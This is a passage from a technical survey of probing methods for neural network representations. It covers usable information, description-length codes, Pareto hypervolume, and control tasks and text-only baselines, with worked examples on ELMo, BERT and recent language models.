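For the experiments, they chose priors that give the learner the same initial predictions with and without the representation, so the score starts at zero. Averaging over all possible parameter settings of an MLP is impractical, so they used only the most plausible setting, found by ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The result is in effect a learning curve for a regularized probe, and the Bayesian theory mainly helps interpret it.

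For English tagging, ALBERT, a lighter variant of BERT, was more informative than both BERT and RoBERTa. In Basque, Marathi and Turkish, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText. The tagging curves for English, Basque and Turkish had almost levelled off by the end of the treebank, but those for grammatical relations were still rising. More labelled text could therefore change how the representations rank on grammatical relations, which a single score from the full treebank would not show.

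### What the researcher still has to choose

None of these definitions specifies which family of probes to use. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately make no claim about which family is correct. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, to be justified on grounds outside the theory. Xu and colleagues note that a complex family can overfit, while a very simple one may be unable to express the relationship. Bayesian mutual information also requires the researcher to choose a prior, and Pimentel and Cotterell say that any prior would be allowed.

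The choice can decide the result. *How High Is 0.6?* applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. The baseline recorded who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. Adding the network's vector to the baseline lowered the accuracy of linear probes by 0.1 percentage points when they labelled each square as black, white or empty. Adding it raised accuracy by 18.0 points when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

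Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, so the two results do not reflect a difference in mutual information. To translate, a probe has to combine the owner of a disc with the player to move, which is the same kind of problem as comparing two numbers in the earlier example. Linear probes cannot solve it, but a nonlinear probe for black and white closed 45% of the gap between the baseline's accuracy and a perfect score. The statement that the network "represents the board" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of probes and the labels.

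A conditional score can also fall because the input has become less informative. *How High Is 0.6?* showed this with small networks trained to combine the results of several studies of one effect. The right weight for each study depends on its sampling error, which the network receives, and on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer from the results. The paper trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of the total weight, scored them by $R^2$ and used the sampling errors as the baseline.

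The network's vector provided about 95% of the available improvement over the baseline, both on ordinary data and on data in which sampling error dominated. On ordinary data, adding the vector to the baseline raised $R^2$ by 0.58, while a linear probe on features of the full input improved on the baseline by 0.62. On the data dominated by sampling error, these gains were only 0.31 and 0.33. Comparing only the vector's gains, 0.58 and 0.31, would wrongly suggest that the representation was about half as good on the second dataset.

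A ceiling from a linear probe is not a strict limit, because a network can create usable information that a linear probe could not extract from the input. This experiment also had a known exact ceiling for each dataset. A probe on the network's vector alone covered 78% of the range from the baseline to that ceiling on ordinary data and 82% on the new data, so the conclusion still holds.

Other recent work uses these ideas outside probing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts usable information because it puts many different comparisons on one scale, in bits. The paper also defines a version for single examples, which can be negative. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one half without the input and one quarter with it, the usable information for that example is −1 bit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the same puzzle as Xu and colleagues, that deterministic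 processing should not be able to add information. It proposes a different measure, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data and excludes whatever looks random to that observer.

Some researchers have gone back from probes to mutual information. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained two-layer MLPs to predict a language model's later vectors from its earlier ones, but found the results inconclusive about whether the model plans ahead. The paper relies instead on the mutual information between compressed summaries of the vectors. By the data-processing inequality, compressing the vectors can lower their mutual information but not raise it, so the estimate depends on the method of compression, much as a probe's score depends on the family of probes used.

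## Scores that count the effort of reading a property out

Usable information does not measure how hard it is to find the best probe, so a property that a probe can learn from 400 sentences gets the same score as one that needs 40,000, as long as both probes end at the same cross-entropy. To account for this difficulty, Voita and Titov proposed using the description length of the labels as the score. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations.

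They imagine a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the vectors for every word in a text, but only Alice has the tags. If they already shared a trained probe, she could use its predictions to compress the tags. A tag to which the probe gives probability $q$ would take $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so the total would be the probe's cross-entropy times the number of tags. But Bob has no trained probe, and he cannot train one without tags. The description length therefore includes the bits needed to give Bob a probe as well as the bits needed to encode the tags.

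Counting the effort separates two cases with the same mutual information. If the vector contains the tag, written as 0 or 1, Alice only has to tell Bob which number stands for which tag. If the vector lists the letters of the sentence, she has to send him the equivalent of a whole tagger.

### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends the probe's weights. The procedure is as follows:

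1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its starting weights and its training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block with a code that treats all labels as equally likely.
3. Both train the probe on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure on the same data, so they end up with the same probe.
4. Alice uses this probe to compress the next block.
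5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has all the labels.

Let $K$ be the number of possible labels, $S$ the number of blocks and $n_i$ the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$. If $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $n_i$ labels, the total cost is

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}} \log_2\frac{1}{q_i(t_j\mid r_j)},$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$th label and $r_j$ its representation. Nobody has to transmit anything in practice. Researchers train the probe on growing shares of the data and add up its losses on the blocks that come next.

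The example below compares two representations, A and B, on 800 binary labels. In the last block, probes on both have a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits, so an ordinary test at that point would not distinguish them.

| Block | Labels | A: bits per label | A: cost | B: bits per label | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
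| 4 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Total | 800 | | 250 | | 390 |

B's code is 140 bits longer because its probe needed more labels to become equally good. If a probe trained on all the data also had a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits per label, it would encode the 800 labels in 160 bits. Voita and Titov attribute the rest of the online code to the probe, which is 90 bits for A and 230 bits for B.

In their experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the share sent so far. There were eleven blocks, so each code required training ten probes. The Penn Treebank's training sentences have 950,028 labels, so the first block had about 950 labels, which took about 5 kilobits to send, and the last had about 475,000.

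### The variational code

With the variational code, Alice pays for the probe directly. She and Bob first agree on a prior over the weights, $\alpha$. Training then produces a second distribution over the weights, $\beta$, instead of a single value for each. The cost is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_j \log_2\frac{1}{q_\theta(t_j\mid r_j)}.$$

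The first term is the code length of the probe, and the second is the code length of the labels, averaged over weights $\theta$ drawn from $\beta$. Training minimizes their sum.

A weight takes fewer bits to encode if its exact value does not matter. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training leaves this distribution unchanged, encoding the weight takes 0 bits. If training keeps the mean at 0 but narrows the standard deviation to 0.1, encoding the weight takes 2.6 bits. Narrowing it to 0.01 raises this to 5.9 bits.

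Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights of zero, which let training remove whole units from the probe. The variational code is therefore useful for seeing how large a probe the task needs. The online code is easier to use because it works with ordinary probes.

### Real tags and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov compared the codes for real tags and for Hewitt and Liang's control labels, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Accuracies are percentages on the test set, and code lengths are in kilobits for the training labels.

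| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Variational: real | Variational: control | Online: real | Online: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but learning the random labels took more bits, so their variational code was 64% longer.

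The lengths are easier to compare between datasets as compression ratios. With 45 equally likely labels, each label costs $\log_2 45 \approx 5.492$ bits, so a code that ignores the vectors needs

$$950{,}028 \times 5.492 \approx 5.217\text{ million bits}.$$

This is 5,095 kilobits if a kilobit is 1,024 bits, the definition that fits the published ratios. The compression ratio is about 31.3 for the real tags (5,095 / 163) and about 19.1 for the control labels (5,095 / 267).

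Some of the extra code length for the control labels comes from the larger probe they need. After pruning, the probe trained on the real tags kept 406 of the 1,024 inputs from the word vectors, 33 units in the first hidden layer and 49 in the second. The probe trained on the control labels kept 427 inputs, 214 units in the first layer and 137 in the second. Leaving out the bias terms, this is about 17,000 weights for the real tags and 127,000 for the control labels, compared with about two million before pruning. Hewitt and Liang had picked smaller probes by hand, while here the training determined the size.

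Control labels would need a long code whatever the representation, because they are independent random draws, one for each word type. Even a perfect code uses, on average, as many bits per type as the entropy of one label. In a corpus with 40,000 types and a label entropy of 4 bits, that is 160,000 bits. Accuracy does not count these bits. The long control code is therefore good evidence that description length detects memorization, but weak evidence that ELMo's vectors contain grammar.

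### Ten probe settings

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with one or two hidden layers and five widths, from 50 to 1,000 units. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the control labels in eight of the ten settings. Both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten.

The lengths for the real tags also hardly changed. On the word vectors, the variational code took 159 to 163 kilobits and the online code 163 to 173. The variational code took 82 to 85 kilobits for the first layer and 99 to 103 for the second. Accuracy also ranked the first layer higher in all ten settings, but by as little as 0.2 percentage points. The ranking by accuracy could change with the random seed, while the ranking by code length stayed the same across the five seeds tested.

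The control codes were much less stable. On the word vectors, the online code for the control labels took 275 kilobits with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 438 kilobits with one of 50 units. Narrow probes memorize poorly, so they encode arbitrary labels inefficiently. Voita and Titov conclude that using description length does not require searching for the right probe. This holds for the order of the scores in these experiments, but the size of the gap between real and control labels still depends on the probe.

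### Trained and untrained networks

In a test without artificial labels, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with the version that had random weights above the trained word vectors. In the table, lengths are in kilobits and the contextual vectors come from the first layer. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the saving from random mixing as a share of the saving from the trained layer.

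| Task | Code | Word vectors | Random layer | Trained layer | Share from random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Variational | 483 | 273 | 209 | 77% |
| Parts of speech | Online | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Type of phrase | Variational | 1,181 | 877 | 603 | 53% |
| Type of phrase | Online | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |
| Semantic roles | Variational | 411 | 306 | 228 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | Online | 381 | 365 | 212 | 9% |

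A semantic role is the part that a phrase plays in an event, such as the doer of the action. Both codes were clearly shorter for the trained layer than for the random one. For parts of speech, the probe was only 2.1 percentage points less accurate on the random layer, but its online code was 53% longer.

Voita and Titov emphasize that the two codes agree, and say that the random network gained less than half as much from context as the trained one. The part-of-speech results do not support the second claim when the gain is measured in kilobits. The size of the effect also depends on the code. For phrases, random mixing accounts for about half of the saving with one code and about an eighth with the other.

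In one case the two codes even ranked the trained and random networks in opposite orders. The task was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, using vectors from the second layer. The variational code was shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 kilobits against 65), so a researcher who reports only one code should say which.

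### Dependence on the amount of data

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compare several scores by plotting a probe's loss on new examples against the number of examples used to train it. An ordinary probe score is one point on this curve. Mutual information corresponds to the end of the curve, where a sufficiently expressive probe has unlimited data. The online description length is the area under the curve from zero examples to the full dataset.

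The ranking of two representations can therefore change with dataset size. In one of their examples, the input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even. The first representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the second is the raw string. A probe can use the noisy copy at once but will never predict the label perfectly. With the raw string, a suitable algorithm can only guess at first, but after slightly more than $d$ examples it can work out the positions and make no further errors.

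If the copy is correct 90% of the time, it needs about 0.469 bits for every label. The raw string needs about 1 bit for each of the first $d$ labels and almost nothing afterwards. For $n \ge d$ labels, the total is therefore about $0.469n$ bits for the copy and $d$ bits for the string. With $d = 100$, the noisy copy has the shorter code up to about 213 labels, after which the raw string does.

Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. With 461 examples, the code for the word vectors was 12% shorter than that for the first layer, but with 474,838 examples it was 76% longer. On small datasets, code length also depends on the order of the examples, so they averaged over several random samples.

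They propose fixing a target loss, $\varepsilon$, and measuring the cost of reaching it. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss after $i$ examples, their surplus description length is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\; L(i)-\varepsilon\big).$$

A simpler version, the sample complexity, is the smallest number of examples at which the loss reaches $\varepsilon$. Once a probe has reached $\varepsilon$, more data no longer changes either score. If the dataset is too small for the probe to reach $\varepsilon$, both scores are lower bounds.

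With a target loss of 0.1, none of ELMo's layers qualified after 461 examples. On the larger dataset, the first layer needed 237,967 examples and the second needed all 474,838. The word vectors never qualified, but they ended at a loss of 0.17, so they would have met a target of 0.2. The researcher no longer has to worry about the arbitrary size of the dataset, but does have to justify the target.

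### Description length in recent work

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, applied a version of the online code to the smallest Chronos-Bolt model, which forecasts time series. They fed it pure sine waves with frequencies from 2 to 250 hertz. In seven tasks, a linear probe had to decide whether a wave's frequency was above or below some threshold. They reported the space saving,

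$$1 - \frac{L}{L_{\text{uniform}}},$$

where $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is the cost with equally likely labels. The saving was close to 1 in all four blocks of the model's decoder, the part that produces the forecast, but lower at the output layer. Accuracy there averaged 95.67% and ranged from 86.05% to 99.52% across the tasks.

With random labels, the saving was zero or slightly negative, so the probe did not score well on noise. The labels were drawn uniformly at random, with no fixed label for each frequency, so this control does not measure how easily the probe could memorize a rule.

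Large differences in code length can look small when the space saving is close to 1. Space saving equals 1 minus the reciprocal of the compression ratio, so the ratios of 31.3 and 19.1 for ELMo's word vectors become 0.968 and 0.948. The savings for the real and control labels are almost the same, although one code is 64% longer than the other.

A short code does not show that the model uses the property either. At all five stages they had probed, Pagani and colleagues erased the linear information separating low from high frequencies, and the typical error in the frequency of the model's forecasts rose only from 137.71 to 140.11 hertz. This is a weak test of use because the unaltered model was accurate mainly below about 25 hertz.

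*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (Astrach and Pinter, 2025) used compression ratios to look for features of speech sounds, such as voicing, in networks that inflect words in seven languages. With shuffled labels, every ratio was below 1, so the code was longer than one that ignored the vectors. Features that depend on several vowels in a word, as in Turkish vowel harmony, compressed better from the network's contextual vectors than from its vectors for single sounds.

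For real labels, a ratio above 1 is weak evidence, because a probe can also save bits by learning how common each label is. If 90% of the labels in a two-way task are the same, their entropy is 0.469 bits per label, so a probe that ignores the representation can reach a ratio of about 2.1 on a large dataset.

An untrained network is a more demanding baseline. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) probed BERT, RoBERTa and the JINA embedding models for the gender of people described in 396,347 short biographies. Compression was highest in the last layer of every model. At one point shortly before the last layer, however, vectors from a randomly initialized copy compressed the labels noticeably better than the trained vectors did. Without the untrained copy, a researcher could have credited training with information that the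 architecture alone preserved.

The online code can also score probes trained on inputs other than a network's vectors. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used it with five language models, including Qwen2.5 7B, to evaluate methods that highlight the words behind a model's answer. They trained a probe on the highlighting scores to predict whether the model had answered from a supplied passage or from memory, and reported the average bits per example. They also estimated mutual information, but warn that this estimate is prone to overfitting because it does not control for complexity.

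### The choice of prior

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that description length depends on the prior over probes. A prior can give any chosen probe a short description. If Alice and Bob assign half of the prior probability to one particular trained tagger, Alice needs only one bit to tell Bob to use it, even if it has a million weights. Such a prior wouldn't be sensible, but less obvious choices also affect which probes count as simple.

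The online code needs no explicit prior over the weights, because Alice never sends them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm and includes no penalty for the model's complexity. Pimentel and colleagues themselves note that this makes it possible to compare probes of any design.

The reply is only partly successful. Suppose that the agreed algorithm is Bayesian, so that it starts from a prior and updates it after every label. The cost of sending the labels one at a time is then

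$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p(t_j\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{j-1})} = \log_2\frac{1}{p(t_1,\ldots,t_n)},$$

with all probabilities conditional on the representations. The right side is the surprise of the whole sequence under the prior, averaged over all settings of the probe. The prior has returned as part of the algorithm.

Ordinary probes have no explicit prior, but their design, starting weights and training procedure also make some rules easier to learn than others. In the ten settings on ELMo's word vectors, these choices had little effect on the real tags, for which the length of the online code varied by 6%. They had much more effect on the control labels, for which the longest code was 59% longer than the shortest. Researchers can check how much the choice of probe affects a result by repeating the measurement with several kinds of probe.

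### Accuracy and complexity on separate axes

Description length adds the bits needed to encode the probe to the bits needed to correct its errors. Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring performance and complexity separately. They train many probes on each representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form the Pareto frontier.

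Their summary score, the Pareto hypervolume, is the area under this frontier. Suppose that complexity runs from 0 to 1 and that three probes have these results:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 80% |
| C | 0.6 | 70% |

Probe B is simpler and more accurate than C, so C is not on the frontier. The best accuracy available is 60% for complexities between 0.2 and 0.5, and 80% from there to 1. The area is

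$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.58.$$

The area depends on where the complexity axis ends and how it is scaled. If the frontiers of two representations cross, stretching part of the axis can change which one has the larger area. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the curves along with the score.

They measured complexity in four ways, two of them for linear probes only:

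- **Rank.** This is the number of independent directions that the probe's table of weights can respond to. Limiting it restricts which functions the probe can compute.
- **Nuclear norm.** This adds up the table's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. A penalty on this sum favours small weights but does not rule out any function.
- **Accuracy on shuffled labels.** This measures how well a probe of the same design can memorize its training data after the labels have been permuted among tokens.
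- **Accuracy on shuffled labels and words.** Shuffling the words too removes any sentence structure that could help the probe memorize.

For each language, task and representation, they trained 100 linear probes, half with a penalty on the nuclear norm and half with a limit on rank. They also trained 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers.

One-hot vectors would rank highest if only simplicity counted, because they make a word's identity, the best single clue to its tag, as easy to read as possible. With the nuclear norm as the measure, they gave the best accuracy for the simplest probes in all five languages. In English tagging, the frontier for all the representations combined consisted of one-hot vectors for simple probes and ALBERT for more complex ones. Scoring by accuracy alone would reduce probing to building the best possible tagger, and every lossless representation would tie in principle.

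When complexity was measured by memorization, simple probes were about as accurate as complex ones, so the frontiers were nearly flat and showed little about the trade-off. Pimentel and colleagues turned to full dependency parsing for a harder test.

For this task they used a simplified parser that receives the vectors but has no layers of its own for combining context. It estimates the probability of each possible head for each word, and these probabilities determine a tree for the whole sentence. Accuracy is the share of words with the correct head. To measure complexity, they shuffled the heads within each sentence and tested how well the parser could memorize the shuffled heads. The table gives the hypervolumes.

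| Language | BERT | fastText | BERT's lead over fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

In English, BERT and ALBERT both scored 0.57, RoBERTa scored 0.54, and fastText scored 0.40. These leads over fastText are much larger than those in tagging, which fits the expectation that context should help most with sentence structure. The exception is Marathi, where fastText scored slightly higher.

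Random and one-hot vectors both encode only the identity of the word, so the gap of 0.04 to 0.08 between their scores must come from the probes. A difference between other representations has to be larger than this to mean much. BERT's lead over fastText is well above this range in English and Finnish and slightly above it in Basque. In Turkish, the lead is only 0.04, half the gap between the random and one-hot vectors there.

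## Choosing a control for sentences, positions and other properties

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because words repeat. A probe that has memorized a random label for "music" can use it again when the word appears in the held-out sentences. Many probes of current language models instead predict a property of a whole text, such as the writer's emotion, or of one step in a chain of reasoning. Whole texts rarely occur twice, so researchers have to assign the control labels to something else that repeats, or use a different baseline.

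### What shuffled labels can detect

Giving each text its own random label does not measure memorization. Even a probe that has memorized every training label must guess the label of a text that was not in the training data, so if no text repeats, it can do no better than guessing.

The probe's capacity hardly matters either. Let $p_k$ be the share of held-out examples with label $k$, and let $r_k$ be how often the probe predicts that label. Shuffling makes the labels independent of the predictions, so the expected accuracy is

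$$\sum_k r_k\,p_k.$$

With $K$ equally common labels, every $p_k$ is $1/K$ and the sum is also $1/K$, regardless of the probe's size. If the labels are uneven, more capacity can even raise selectivity, when it should lower it. Suppose there are two labels, and 90% of examples have the first. A probe that always predicts the first label scores 90% on the control. A probe that has memorized noise, and predicts the labels 90% and 10% of the time, scores $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%. If both probes had the same accuracy on the real task, the memorizing probe's selectivity would be eight points higher.

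*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) used a shuffled-label control on a three-way task. The researchers gave language models a question with five documents and trained linear probes to predict whether the documents answered the question, lacked the answer or contradicted each other. In the 13 models with a control, accuracy on the real labels ranged from 69% to 91%. With shuffled labels, it averaged 33.2% ± 1.3 percentage points and ranged from 32.6% to 34.1%. Sampling 1,435 test examples would alone produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Subtracting the control accuracy breaks ties but otherwise leaves the 13 models in the same order.

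Huq and colleagues conclude that their probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes. Their shuffled-label control cannot support the second part, because a probe that had memorized every arbitrary training label would also have scored about one third on new examples. This limitation matters for their results on OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, where an MLP reached 83% on validation data and the linear probe 73%. Hewitt and Liang designed their control to help judge whether such a gain comes from the probe, but shuffled labels cannot help with this because both probes would have an expected accuracy of one third.

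General advice can obscure this distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, defines control tasks as random labels on inputs and lists control-task baselines among its standards for probing research. It treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. A researcher who followed this advice with one random label per text would report accuracy minus chance and call it selectivity.

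Shuffled labels are still useful for checking the experiment itself. A control score clearly above chance suggests that information about the held-out labels has reached the probe, or that the researcher has selected a lucky result. Suppose a researcher tries 29 layers on 800 held-out texts with ten equally common labels, and reports the best layer. With shuffled labels, each layer has an expected accuracy of 10% and a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If the layers' results were independent, the best of them would score about 12%. The researcher can detect this inflation only by repeating every step with the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer.

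A shuffled-label control misses leaks that come from the texts rather than the labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed models with stories that each had a Chinese and an English version. They trained a separate probe for each language so that no probe would be tested on a translation of a story from its training data. A shuffled-label control would not have exposed this overlap, because the two versions of a story would have received unrelated labels. A control that gave both versions the same random label could have exposed it.

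### Emotions and a baseline made from the words

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama 3.2 3B for ten emotions, using 400 short descriptions of situations for each. They averaged each description's token vectors at each layer and trained linear probes on 3,200 of the 4,000 descriptions. They chose layer 11 by cross-validation on the training data. The table gives accuracy on the 800 held-out descriptions.

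| Classifier | Accuracy | Lead of the layer-11 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% | 53.0 points |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5% | 9.1 points |
| Word-frequency classifier | 54.6% | 9.0 points |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% | – |

The word-frequency classifier does not use the language model. It uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that occur in few other texts. The probe's lead of 53 points over shuffled labels shows that it found a real relationship between the vectors and the emotions, but the word-frequency classifier finds most of this relationship too. The probe classifies only about 72 more descriptions correctly, which is a fifth of the number that the word-frequency classifier got wrong.

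The 10.6% does not rule out memorization. Each vector has 3,072 numbers, so a linear probe without a penalty on its weights could probably have fitted all 3,200 shuffled training labels.

The comparison with word frequencies works like a control function. Pimentel and colleagues reduced each contextual vector to its word and measured what the vector added. Word frequencies preserve the words of a description but not their order, so the nine points estimate what layer 11 adds, in accuracy instead of bits.

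This comparison does not exactly match a control function, which takes the representation as its input. Bollepally and colleagues instead counted the words in the text, and those counts may not be recoverable from an averaged vector. The two classifiers also make errors of their own, as in the estimates of gain. The word-frequency classifier has to learn what each word indicates from 3,200 short texts, and it cannot use words it did not see in training. The probe on the input embeddings had pretrained vectors, which tend to be similar for related words, yet it scored almost the same, so unfamiliar words are unlikely to explain the whole lead.

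The hidden vectors' lead over word frequencies depends on which emotions are compared. In cross-validation, probes on the vectors told "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0% accuracy, against 87.5% for word frequencies. The lead was smaller for "devastated" and "sad", at 75.5% against 66.7%, and word frequencies did slightly better for "afraid" and "terrified", at 61.4% against 60.3%. A shuffled-label control has an expected accuracy of 50% on every pair, so someone using it would have credited the vectors with ten points of information about the difference between "afraid" and "terrified".

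A text-only baseline can also separate models that look alike under a shuffled-label control. Yu and colleagues trained probes to predict five facts about the characters in their stories, such as whether a character had acted intentionally. In all five language models, probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance, and those trained on the real labels scored higher. But the real probes beat a word-frequency classifier across most layers in only three models, which had four to eight billion weights. In the two smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, much of the information that probes can decode may be available from the story's vocabulary alone.

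A low score for a text-only baseline is informative only if the baseline could have used the obvious shortcuts. In the experiment with five documents, a word-frequency classifier scored 35.6%, and a model that classifies whether one text follows from another scored 36.9% without any training on the task. Huq and colleagues' probes scored 33 to 55 points more than the word-frequency classifier across all 16 language models. But each contradictory case included two copies of a document that differed in the answer. A program that searched for nearly identical documents could probably find most of these cases, while word frequencies in the combined text give no direct way to compare documents. The probes may therefore have detected the duplication instead of the contradiction.

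No text-only baseline is right for every purpose. The representation is computed from the text, so a strong enough text classifier could match any probe. Researchers should therefore name the baseline when they report a result, as in "nine points better than word frequencies".

### Labels attached to positions

In a chain of reasoning, the tokens differ from question to question, but every chain has a first token, a second and so on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore bases its control on these positions instead of word types. Its probes predict whether patching a vector into another run will give the right answer, and they could score well just by recognizing early positions, where patching succeeds more often.

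The fixed-label control gives each position one random label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

A small example shows why preserving the success rate matters. Suppose that half of the vectors are early and succeed 40% of the time, and the other half are late and succeed 10% of the time. Early vectors then make up 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures. A probe that knows only the position ranks a random success above a random failure with probability

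$$0.8 \times 0.6 + \tfrac12\,(0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6) = 0.70,$$

where the second term splits the ties evenly. This probability is the AUROC, for which chance is 0.5. Shuffling within positions leaves it at 0.70, so the probe's selectivity is zero, as it should be.

The table gives the AUROC with real labels and with each control, followed by the two selectivities. The control scores for single tasks are calculated from the published selectivities, and some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

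| Model and task | Real labels | Fixed-label control | Within-position control | Selectivity, fixed-label | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, mean of 25 tasks | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mean of 25 tasks | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |
| LLaMA, multistep arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.132 | 0.180 |
| LLaMA, object counting | 0.877 | 0.642 | 0.531 | 0.235 | 0.346 |
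| Qwen, causal judgement | 0.524 | 0.545 | 0.482 | −0.021 | 0.042 |

Selectivity against the fixed-label control measures how much better the probe learned the real outcomes than arbitrary facts about positions. The paper interprets it as information the probe decodes beyond the position, which goes too far. If success rates fall steadily along the chain, a linear probe may learn that trend more easily than arbitrary labels. A probe that used only the position could then have positive selectivity.

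The within-position control rules out this explanation, so the average selectivities against this control are good evidence that the probes can distinguish successes from failures at the same position. The control also shows a difference between two LLaMA tasks with almost the same AUROC on the real labels. Success rates by position alone gave an AUROC of 0.699 in multistep arithmetic but only 0.531 in object counting.

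However, a positive selectivity can mean little. On causal judgement, Qwen's probe was barely above chance, and 0.018 of its 0.042 selectivity came from the control falling below chance.

Neither control accounts for how difficult each question is. Some questions have many more successful vectors than others, and a probe that recognized easy questions would keep its advantage on new ones. Shuffling the labels within each question would preserve that question's success rate, and so test whether the probe can tell successful vectors from failed ones in the same chain.

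### Two sets of texts that differ in more than one way

Sometimes the property is membership in a set. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its items during training, so the model's score partly reflects memory. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained linear probes to separate the items of a suspect test from reference items that the model had probably not seen. The probes might detect the model's familiarity with the test, or a difference in topic, style or length.

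Braun's control has two parts. The first runs random labels through the whole procedure to check for leaks in steps such as scaling the vectors or dividing the data. The second uses the strongest available classifier of surface differences to measure how well the two sets can be separated without the model's memory. This classifier combines averaged input embeddings, character sequences, simple measures such as length, and the probabilities that an independent language model gives to the text.

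The obvious score, the probe's accuracy minus the surface classifier's, turned out to be unreliable. Braun simulated data without contamination and varied the number of surface features. With 96 features, the same number as in the simulated activations, the surface classifier's accuracy was 65.2%, and a test based on the largest difference in any layer wrongly reported contamination 3% of the time. Using 1,200 features, which was meant to make the control more thorough, weakened it because the surface classifier was harder to fit. Its accuracy fell to 57.0%, and the false alarm rate rose to 98.8%.

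Braun's solution was to compare layers using weights that add up to zero. If $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $B$ is the surface classifier's accuracy, then

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - B) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,A_\ell,$$

because the $B$ terms cancel. The score now measures how accuracy changes with depth, so it would miss a memory signal that was equally strong in every layer. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read with depth. To correct for this, Braun split the reference items into two groups that differed on the surface, measured how well a probe separated them at each layer, and subtracted the result.

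The correction worked in simulations but was very noisy on real models. In four audits of deliberately contaminated models, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the distribution Braun used to judge significance. When Braun included this variation, one result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The two-part control is a sensible way to rule out false alarms, but the method has not yet detected contamination in a real model, even in those known to have it.

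### Numerical properties

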